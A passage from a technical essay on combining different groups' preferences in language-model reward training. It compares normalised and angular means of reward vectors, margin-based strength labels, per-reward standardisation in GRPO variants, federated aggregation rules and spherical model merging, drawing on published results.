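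The theorem allows any reward function, so it matters less when rewards are linear. If a group compares enough varied responses, even error-free ordinal labels determine the direction of its reward, which fixes the trade-offs between prompts. But the data must include pairs in which the relevant features conflict. If medical accuracy varies only between medical answers and spelling only between essays, error-free labels show that the group likes both, but not which it likes more.

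### From prompts to groups

The impossibility proof still works if we replace the two prompts with two groups. Suppose one model is better for group A and another is better for group B. In one case A has more at stake, and in the other B does. The groups' preference directions are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only directions must select the same model in both. In one of the cases, that model produces less total utility than the other would. The normalised mean, the angular mean and voting on rankings all have this problem.

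However, Whitfill and Slocum's solution, asking people how much each improvement is worth, is harder to apply when combining different groups' preferences. Their theorem is about one person's preference, which they interpret as the developer's, and they say they are not solving a social choice problem. A developer can say whether a medical correction is worth more than two improvements in style, but neither A nor B can settle how much A's gain should count against B's. The theorem shows that directions omit something a utilitarian needs, but not that a fitted length supplies it.

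Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and the website Chatbot Arena. The labellers reported that these answers took about 6% to 10% longer than ordinary comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. This keeps the differences in intensity between one person's answers but removes the overall differences between people, much like putting groups on a common scale before averaging.

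They justify the division with a theorem about rescaling a single reward, but dividing several people's amounts by different constants can change a joint fit. The division makes sense if all five labellers are imperfectly reporting the same preference and use the money scale differently. It makes less sense if they want different things and some have more at stake.

The training results support measuring how strong a person's preferences are relative to each other. Whitfill and Slocum changed DPO so that the difference between the model's implicit rewards for two responses had to match the amount the labeller stated. In their most direct test, labellers judged two models that differed on three prompts, both response by response and as a whole. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods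 disagreed, training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 91.7% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.3%.

In a simulation that used an existing reward model as the true preference, the modified method reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO. On the real payment data, it scored the preferred response higher about as often as DPO did (51.6% against 51.1%). It did better than DPO when pairs were weighted by the stated amounts (56.7% against 52.8%) and worse on pairs that differed only in style (55.6% against 66.7%), so it traded some accuracy on minor points for more on important ones. None of these tests compares intensities between groups.

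### Labels for the strength of a preference

A cheaper way to collect intensity is to ask annotators whether the preferred response is slightly better or much better. The annotators for *Llama 2* used four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta added a margin m to the loss, with a larger m for stronger preferences:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

Adding a margin to the loss widens the fitted reward gap between two responses. Suppose annotators choose response x over response y 73% of the time and always report the same strength of preference. The fitted gap is 1 without a margin, 1.65 with a margin of 1, and 3.54 with a margin of 3. A group that reports stronger preferences for the same choices therefore gets a longer reward vector.

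Meta found that the margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially when the two responses clearly differed. The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, which Meta warned could disturb later reinforcement learning. For Llama 3, Meta removed the margin because it brought "diminishing improvements after data scaling", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tried multiplying the loss by the strength label instead of subtracting a margin:

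−m·log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

With labels from 1 to 3, a "much better" counts as much as three "slightly better" choices. If everyone reports the same strength for a pair, the fitted gap doesn't change. The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on 6,766 pairs. The scaled loss reached 92.7% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench, against 91.5% for both the ordinary loss and the margin loss. But when they used the three losses in DPO, the resulting language models scored nearly the same on the benchmark Arena-Hard (52.9, 52.8 and 52.6).

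These tests provide little evidence about the value of length, because accuracy on pairs depends only on how a reward model ranks them. In principle, strength labels could help a pooled fit take intensity into account. In the earlier example, 70% of users mildly favour x, 30% strongly favour y, and the pooled fit puts x first, which is wrong by the utilitarian standard. Suppose the users who favour x label all their choices 1 and those who favour y label all theirs 3. The scaled loss then puts y ahead by 0.63 and the margin loss by 0.15, compared with 0.2 for the average of the users' rewards. But the users who favour y would gain the same influence if they cared no more than anyone else and just tended to choose stronger labels.

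Wang and colleagues' data are also poorly suited to studying conflicts between groups, because the researchers removed much of the disagreement. They averaged the three most similar labels for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these labels differed widely, and excluded another 22% whose average rounded to zero. Before this cleaning, annotators agreed only moderately on direction and strength, with a score of 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement.

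*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced more than 75% of the disagreements in two datasets to causes other than error, such as wordiness, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. It also found that the gap between two fitted scores is a poor measure of how divided people are. On one dataset, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave its favoured response an average winning probability of 79% when annotators agreed and 80% when they were divided. Training on every individual label gave 67% and 66%. At least for these models, discarding the size of the gap would lose very little information about agreement.

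Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, therefore set the margin by agreement instead of stated strength. They asked a language model for ten simulated judgments of each pair, and used a margin of 1 if all ten agreed and 0 if they split evenly. On 106 test pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and human estimates of how users would divide rose from 0.57 to 0.63. This margin doesn't measure intensity, because a pair gets the largest margin even if everyone only mildly prefers the same response.

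### Two recent studies

Graded answers can be useful even when people use the scale differently, provided the method learns how they use it. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, with answers on an 11-point scale. They also converted the answers to five-point and two-point scales. They then predicted how 19 of the people had answered a question from the answers of up to 20 others.

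One study compared a simple average of the answers, adjusted towards a typical distribution, with a neural network that could learn each person's habits. With two-point answers, the network needed about 17 people to match an average over 18. It needed 44% fewer people with five-point answers and 54% fewer with 11-point answers. Under losses closer to those of reward modelling, the reductions were 29% and 36%. One possible reason is that a mildly negative answer from a habitually harsh person suggests that others will be positive.

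Kagrecha and colleagues point out that RLHF developers often collect graded preferences and then reduce them to a choice between two responses. Their result suggests that discarding the grades wastes data. But the grades help by showing what each person's answers predict about other people's, which doesn't require one person's "+5" to mean as much as another's. The questions were also about social attitudes, not language model responses.

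Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, published in September 2026, combine strength labels with an estimate of noise. They let each prompt have its own noise scale q, because some prompts are unclear or hard to judge. Choices between two responses then reveal only the reward gap divided by q. Their best-performing approach uses the score

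(reward gap − margin) / q

in the loss. The margin is in fixed reward units, so it can sometimes separate the gap from the noise.

Suppose annotators compare three responses to one prompt, and the margins are 1 for the first over the second, 1 for the second over the third, and 3 for the first over the third. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the unknown reward gaps and leaves (3 − 1 − 1)/q = 1/q, which determines q. If the last margin were 2, the result would be zero and q would remain unknown. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in general, known scores identify q unless each response can be assigned a number so that every margin equals the difference between the numbers of the two responses compared.

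Most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses, which is not enough to identify q, so they train a small network to predict q from the prompt, using the errors of preliminary models on held-out prompts. They limit q to between 1/2 and 2, and don't claim that it measures annotator noise. The next table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model trained with each method beat one trained with ordinary DPO, on 800 prompts from the HelpSteer3 dataset. In the last two rows, the method also divides each response's implicit reward by its number of tokens.

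| Method | Wins against DPO |
|---|---|
| Fixed margins | 54.8% |
| Margins and learned q | 55.8% |
| Margins and token adjustment, q = 1 | 56.6% |
| Margins, token adjustment and learned q | 65.3% |

Another reward model judged the responses. On the benchmark AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the full method beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers in 21.6% of comparisons, compared with 17.8% when q was fixed at 1 and 16.4% for DPO. All these figures come from single training runs, and the full method needs five extra preliminary models. With a 1-billion-parameter model, fixed margins alone won only 50.6% of comparisons with DPO on the 800 prompts. Strength labels seem to help most when the method also models how reliable they are.

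A developer could try the same approach with a separate q for each group instead of each prompt. As with the anchor questions, this would make the groups' scales comparable only if "much better" meant the same difference in utility in every group.

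## Evidence from language-model training

No published experiment appears to have compared the angular mean with parameter averaging on reward models for language models. The closest tests, by Baharav and colleagues, used linear rewards for self-driving cars, food donation and kidney allocation. The evidence from language-model training is therefore indirect. It shows how differences in scale affect training in practice and how developers already use directions.

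A direct test would check whether a guarantee proved by Baharav and colleagues holds on real responses. They prove that if the features are spherically symmetric, the angular mean satisfies individual proportionality in the long run, meaning that each group agrees with it on at least a fraction of pairs equal to the group's population share. For two groups an angle γ apart, the angular mean lies (1 − α)γ from the group with share α, so that group agrees with it on a fraction 1 − (1 − α)γ/180° of pairs. This is at least α because γ is at most 180°. The theorem covers any number of groups. The normalised mean has no such guarantee, because an exactly opposed minority agrees with it on no pairs.

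On the original data, the worst-served participant agreed with the two means on almost the same share of pairs, about 58% for food donation, 81% for cars and 33% for kidneys. With only the two most divisive features, the two means gave different results, which the table converts into the worst-served participant's agreement.

| Data, two features | Participants | Normalised mean | Angular mean |
|---|---|---|---|
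| Food donation | 19 | 10% | 15% |
| Cars | 137 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Kidneys | 404 | 0.07% | 0.8% |

The angular mean does better each time, but one person among 404 has a share of only 0.25%, so proportionality guarantees them very little. Proportionality matters more when there are a few large groups, a case nobody has tested on language models.

### Separately trained networks share no coordinates

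Reward vectors from different networks are not comparable, which is one obstacle to such a test. Suppose one network's first feature is detail and its second is plainness, while another network has them in the opposite order. Group A, which cares only about detail, has the reward vector (1, 0) in the first network and (0, 1) in the second. The two models give every response the same score, but their vectors are 90° apart. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), rewards plainness as much as detail in either network. Real networks have thousands of internal features, and there is no reason to expect the same order in networks trained from different random starting points.

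Lengths are also hard to compare across models. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a test that adds a direction representing a concept to a model's internal state and measures the change in reward. One step towards agreeing with the user raised the reward by 1.00 in the reward model Skywork and by 0.003 in another, ArmoRM. Neither a step nor a point of reward has a common size across the two models, so these results don't show that Skywork gives agreement 300 times as much weight.

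Training reward models from the same network usually keeps their features roughly aligned, but it doesn't equalise their reward scales. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, fine-tuned copies of one 1.4-billion-parameter model on different preference datasets and scored the same harmlessness data with each copy. The gaps between the rewards for preferred and rejected responses differed considerably in mean and spread between copies. The training datasets covered different tasks and came from different annotators, so these gaps don't measure how strongly the annotators held their preferences.

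### Linear rewards on shared features

One way to avoid this obstacle is to use linear rewards on frozen shared features, as in the set-up used so far, so that all the vectors have the same coordinate system. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) takes this approach with LoRe's shared reward functions, and cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to fit a new annotator's weights.

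The features can also be readable, as in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which scores responses on a rubric of behaviours and fits one weight per item. The experiments used 89 of the rubric's 329 items because many of the others rarely applied. On a test of helpfulness and harmfulness, the linear reward agreed with neural reward models about as often as they agreed with one another when the underlying language model was Gemma or Qwen, but less often when it was GPT-OSS. A linear reward can therefore be a reasonable approximation, but the language model supplied both the rubric scores and the rankings, so the test provides little evidence about how well the weights capture human preferences.

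Even when users' weight vectors share coordinates, the angle between them may not show how much the users disagree. Suppose the two shared reward functions are "more detail" and "less detail", and one user has the weights (1, 0) while another has (0, 1). These users disagree about every pair of responses, but their weight vectors are only 90° apart. LoRe's original weights cannot be negative, so no two users' weight vectors can be more than 90° apart, however much the users disagree. Freedman drops this restriction, but the angles still depend on which reward functions the system learns.

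Freedman's simulated annotators show how much the choice of rule might matter in a population with moderate disagreement. Each annotator has weights on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The sixteenth-century cohort is 75% traditionalists, with typical weights (0.5, −1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2), and 25% reformists, with typical weights (1.0, −0.3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.3). The twentieth-century cohort is half traditionalists and half liberals. Treating the traditionalists, reformists and liberals in each cohort as separate groups gives the following directions.

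| Cohort | Angle between groups | Raw average, from traditionalists | Normalised mean | Angular mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 36° | 6° | 9° | 9° |
| 20th century | 62° | 28° | 31° | 31° |

The traditionalists' vector is about 50% longer than the reformists' and 20% longer than the liberals', but the two averaging rules give directions only about 3° apart. That difference would reverse the ranking of fewer than 2% of pairs if the features were symmetric. The rules differ greatly only when the groups' vectors are further apart in direction or differ more in length.

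Freedman uses each annotator's reward model to rank a set of candidate responses, then combines the rankings by instant runoff instead of averaging the vectors. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-place rankings. Freedman chose this rule because language models often produce near-identical responses, and adding a near-copy can change the result of a Borda count but not of an instant runoff.

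### Directions from scores on common responses

The other solution is to use the reward models' scores instead of their parameters. A developer collects several responses to each prompt, N in total, and scores them all with every group's reward model. From each score, the developer subtracts that model's average score for the prompt. This gives group g a list s_g of N centred scores. Dividing s_g by its Euclidean length gives a direction in a space with one coordinate per response, where reward models with different architectures can be compared.

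For linear rewards, the angle between two groups' lists is the whitened angle, whose cosine is the correlation between the groups' scores. In the "more detail" and "less detail" example, the two lists correctly point in opposite directions.

The angular mean can be computed from these correlations alone. With the same extra factors for distant groups as before, the reward for a new response x is

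combined reward = Σ p_g · (δ_g / sin δ_g) · r_g(x) / N(r_g),

where δ_g is again the angle between the group's direction and the result, and N(r_g) is the standard deviation of the group's centred scores. Leaving out the factor δ_g / sin δ_g gives the normalised mean. A developer can thus use either rule without averaging any network parameters, by running every group's reward model and adding the outputs.

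The choice of responses still matters, as it does whenever one divides by a standard deviation. But angles between scores should predict disagreement about those responses better than angles between parameters, which greatly overstated how often the vectors disagreed in the digital-twin experiment.

### Adding rewards of different scales

In reinforcement learning, developers usually add the outputs of several reward models instead of merging their parameters. For linear rewards the two methods are equivalent, so adding outputs raises the same problem of scale.

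Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common training method that samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. The "group" in its name is the set of responses, not a group of people. Suppose the total reward for annotator groups A and B is 0.6·r_A + 0.4·r_B, and B's scores have three times the spread of A's. B's part of the total then varies twice as much as A's. Dividing the total by its standard deviation scales both parts equally, so B's part still varies twice as much.

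MO-GRPO (2025) and GDPO (2026), two variants of GRPO, standardise each reward separately before adding them. Both therefore use the normalised mean, with the standard deviation as the divisor, recomputed for each prompt. In the example, the standard deviations of A's and B's parts would then be in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4, whatever the original scales.

Recomputing it each time causes a problem when a group has little preference among the responses to a prompt. For example, B's scores for four responses might differ by no more than 0.03.

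| Response | A's score (60%) | B's score (40%) | Weighted sum | Sum after separate standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 3 | 0.00 | 1.80 | 0.27 |
| x | 2 | 0.03 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| y | 1 | 0.02 | 0.61 | −0.09 |
| z | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.98 |

The plain sum favours w. Standardising puts x first because it scales up B's tiny differences to match the other group's. If B's differences are only noise in the fitted model, this ranking is a result of noise. Using one standard deviation per group, calculated over a large set of prompts, avoids this.

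Standardising each reward separately does preserve a distinction that ordinary GRPO loses, between a response that wins on one reward and a response that wins on several. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two sampled responses. For one prompt, the second response wins on one reward and ties on the other. For another prompt, it wins on both. GRPO gives the winner a standardised score of +1 each time, because it divides by the spread of the total reward. Standardising separately and then adding gives +1 for the first prompt and +2 for the second. This case motivates GDPO, which then standardises the sums over the whole batch, keeping the two-to-one ratio. If each reward came from a different group of people, a change that both groups want would therefore affect training more than a change that only one group wants.

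An earlier method, from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), bends each reward before adding it:

u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards changes r and r_ref equally, so it has no effect. But the transformation is not neutral about scale. It flattens gains above the reference and leaves losses far below it almost unchanged. Raising a response from four units below the reference to three below adds 0.97, while raising it from three above to four above adds 0.03. If a group's vector triples in length, the penalty for a response that used to be one unit below the reference grows 3.8-fold, while the bonus for one that used to be one unit above grows only 1.7-fold. A group with a long vector therefore gains something close to a veto over responses it dislikes.

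Training strength can also act as a hidden scale. Training multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β), so taking the geometric mean of several trained models' probabilities averages their values of r/β. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) studies three language models that repeatedly combine their neighbours' beliefs in this way and then train on their own rewards. The predicted winner is the response with the largest sum of rewards, with each model's reward weighted by its influence in the network and divided by its β.

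A test of the angular mean would also have to control for response length, because all three models in the experiment drifted towards longer responses. In data not balanced for length, the shared drift had a correlation of 0.53 with the difference in length, while the central model's own reward had a correlation of only 0.02. An aggregation rule could therefore seem to predict the outcome merely because the responses it scored higher were longer.

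### Combining group rewards in federated training

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared ways of combining rewards during training. In its federated set-up, each group keeps its data private and sends only reward scores to a central server. The groups were countries in the Pew Global Attitudes surveys, and the data contained 2,554 multiple-choice questions. A two-billion-parameter Gemma model predicted how people would answer, and each country's reward measured how well the prediction matched a local model of that country's answers.

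The server combined the rewards by taking their average, minimum or maximum, or by an adaptive rule based on the formula

(1/a) · log(average of exp(a·r_g)).

Large positive values of *a* approach the maximum, large negative values approach the minimum, and values near zero give the average. The formula comes from Park and colleagues, who show that combining rewards can be equivalent to combining people's choice probabilities. Their result requires a Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. It also requires everyone's rewards to share a lower bound, which fixes a common zero point.

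*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the version with negative a to guard against errors in a set of reward models. If eight of ten models give a response a high score and two give it a low score, caution makes sense because all ten are supposed to measure the same thing and the high scores may be mistakes. When the ten models instead represent groups of people, the same formula gives extra weight to the two dissenting groups, which needs a moral justification rather than a statistical one.

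Srewa and colleagues' adaptive rule gives each country its own value of a, which is higher if the model has served that country badly so far. Because these values add up to one and the rewards are mostly between 0 and 1, the formula behaves much like an average weighted by need. A country whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 (e) times the other's weight.

However, the adaptive rule switches to the plain average whenever a fairness index reaches 0.9, which happens when the standard deviation of the countries' rewards is at most about a third of their mean. When the reward was the cosine similarity between predicted and actual answers, the index was about 0.99, so the adaptive rule was nearly always the same as the plain average. Both methods raised the average similarity from 0.82, for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, to about 0.92.

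The rules differed more when the model had to rank the options. The table shows the results of training with a reward for placing options in the correct position.

| Rule | Average score | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The worst-served country did slightly better under the plain average than under the adaptive rule, although Srewa and colleagues conclude that the adaptive rule best protects the worst-served group. The 0.61 they cite for the adaptive reward is the average score. Even training on the minimum reward didn't help that country. The differences are small and there are no error bars, so the safest reading is that the plain average was hard to beat.

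The experiment also does not test what happens when groups use different scales, because every country's reward came from the same formula. The server standardised the rewards before each training update, but only after combining them, which is too late to correct a difference in scale between countries. The adaptive rule could make such a difference worse. If one country's recorded score fell from 0.9 to 0.45 only because it used a compressed scale, the rule would increase its weight as if it were badly served, multiplying that weight relative to the others by about 90.

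### Rating scales and disagreement

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, presented at AAAI-26) varies the steps that come before any group rewards exist. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to use five-point scales to rate responses to prompts about gender. They used the ratings to fine-tune seven language models with DPO, then had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' responses.

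Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for yes-or-no ratings. This fits the earlier evidence that strength labels can help. But the yes-or-no version also had less data because it left out all neutral ratings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the finer scale.

The handling of disagreement made a larger difference.

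| Treatment of several ratings for one response | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep them all | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Use the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating also provides more training examples, which might explain why it did better than using the majority rating. The number of examples can't explain why averaging did better than using one person's rating, since both produce one label per response. Averaging keeps some information about how strongly people disagree, which was useful in this experiment.

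This modestly supports keeping intensity when combining ratings, though the outcome measured was toxicity rather than how well the model served each group. A group that wanted a blunter model would consider the largest reduction in toxicity the worst result.

The study also gives reason to doubt that demographic categories are the right groups to average. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, a difference about a seventh the size of the total effect of training. Within each demographic group, agreement on toxicity was low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Disagreement within a group shortens its fitted vector, so a group's weight in a raw average would depend partly on how much its members agree. Normalising the vectors would remove that weighting, but each group's direction would still describe many of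 its members poorly.

In a further experiment, Ali and colleagues trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.243 when toxicity was the only aim, while emotional awareness improved by about 0.08 either way. Combining two aims can therefore reduce the gain on one without helping the other. GRPO, which standardises rewards within each set of sampled responses, reduced toxicity by only 0.020. The two methods differ in so many other ways that this comparison cannot isolate the effect of standardising.

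### User preferences as directions

Some systems already represent what a user wants as a direction. In directional preference alignment, a method from 2024, a reward model gives each response separate scores for helpfulness and verbosity. The user chooses a unit vector, (cos θ, sin θ), to weight the two scores, and the language model learns to produce responses with a high weighted sum. Fixing the vector's length loses nothing here because the vector represents only one user.

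Such a model may perform poorly for directions that were rare in its training. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, deal with this without retraining:

1. Choose five directions within 30° of the one the user wants.
2. Generate one response for each.
3. Score all five responses by the user's original direction and return the best.

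They compared this with generating five responses for the original direction and choosing the best. For the model trained with directional preference alignment, the neighbourhood method won 55% of comparisons on the UltraFeedback dataset when the user's direction was at 10°, and 69% at 45°, which is further from the training data. An ordinary instruction-tuned model gained even more on one dataset, where the method won 94% of comparisons at 45°, but almost nothing on another. GPT-4o-mini judged these comparisons, and a smaller study with human raters also favoured the method.

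One assumption behind averaging directions is that rotating a direction by a small angle changes response scores only slightly, and the experiment supports it. When Mao and colleagues rotated a direction by 5° or 10°, the old and new scores had correlations of about 0.98 to 0.99. The correlations would equal the cosines of these angles, 0.996 and 0.985, if scores along the original direction and the perpendicular direction it was rotated toward were uncorrelated and had equal variances.

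This evidence comes from a method that always serves one user's direction and works by staying close to it, so it does not support the angular mean as a compromise between distant groups. If the training data contained only directions near those of groups A and B, a merged direction could fall in the kind of gap where these models do badly. A developer using such a model might do better to give each group its own direction.

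### Spherical averaging of model weights

The mathematics of the angular mean does appear in language-model training, but in the merging of whole models. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) moves between two vectors along the arc that joins them. For two vectors a and b of equal length at an angle Ω, the point a fraction t of the way along is

[sin((1 − t)Ω)·a + sin(tΩ)·b] / sin Ω.

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) between two groups' preference directions, a and b, gives their angular mean when the interpolation weight t is b's population share. WARP (2024), a method from Google DeepMind, uses reinforcement learning to train several copies of a model from the same starting point, merges the changes to their weights with SLERP, and then moves the result part of the way back towards the start. For more than two models, the merging toolkit mergekit offers the Karcher mean, another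 name for the Fréchet mean on a sphere.

SLERP helps here because it preserves length. Changes from separate training runs are often nearly perpendicular. The plain average of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 71% as long as either, so it would lose much of what training achieved. This reason for using SLERP doesn't carry over to the angular mean of preferences, which is attractive because it ignores length.

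When two models' changes have equal length and equal weight, the plain average and SLERP point in the same direction, halfway between the changes. A better result from SLERP then shows only that its longer vector works better. It provides no evidence about which direction is best, so it doesn't help in choosing between the normalised mean and the angular mean.

The merged models also don't represent groups with conflicting interests. WARP's copies all train on the same reward, so they differ by chance and not because people want different things. Success means a higher reward or a better benchmark score for the merged model, and there is no minority that could lose. Hahami and colleagues note that averaging the weights of several reward models improves robustness but loses the information in their disagreement. That is often worthwhile when the disagreement is error, but a fair rule for combining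 the preferences of different groups has to use the disagreement between them.

The angle between two models' weights also does not measure how much the models disagree about responses. A network's output is not a linear function of all its weights, so the agreement formula does not apply. Two models whose weights are 90° apart might rank nearly every pair of responses the same way, and a small change to one important layer could reverse many rankings. A developer testing fairness between groups would have to measure how often each group's members agree with the merged model's choices.
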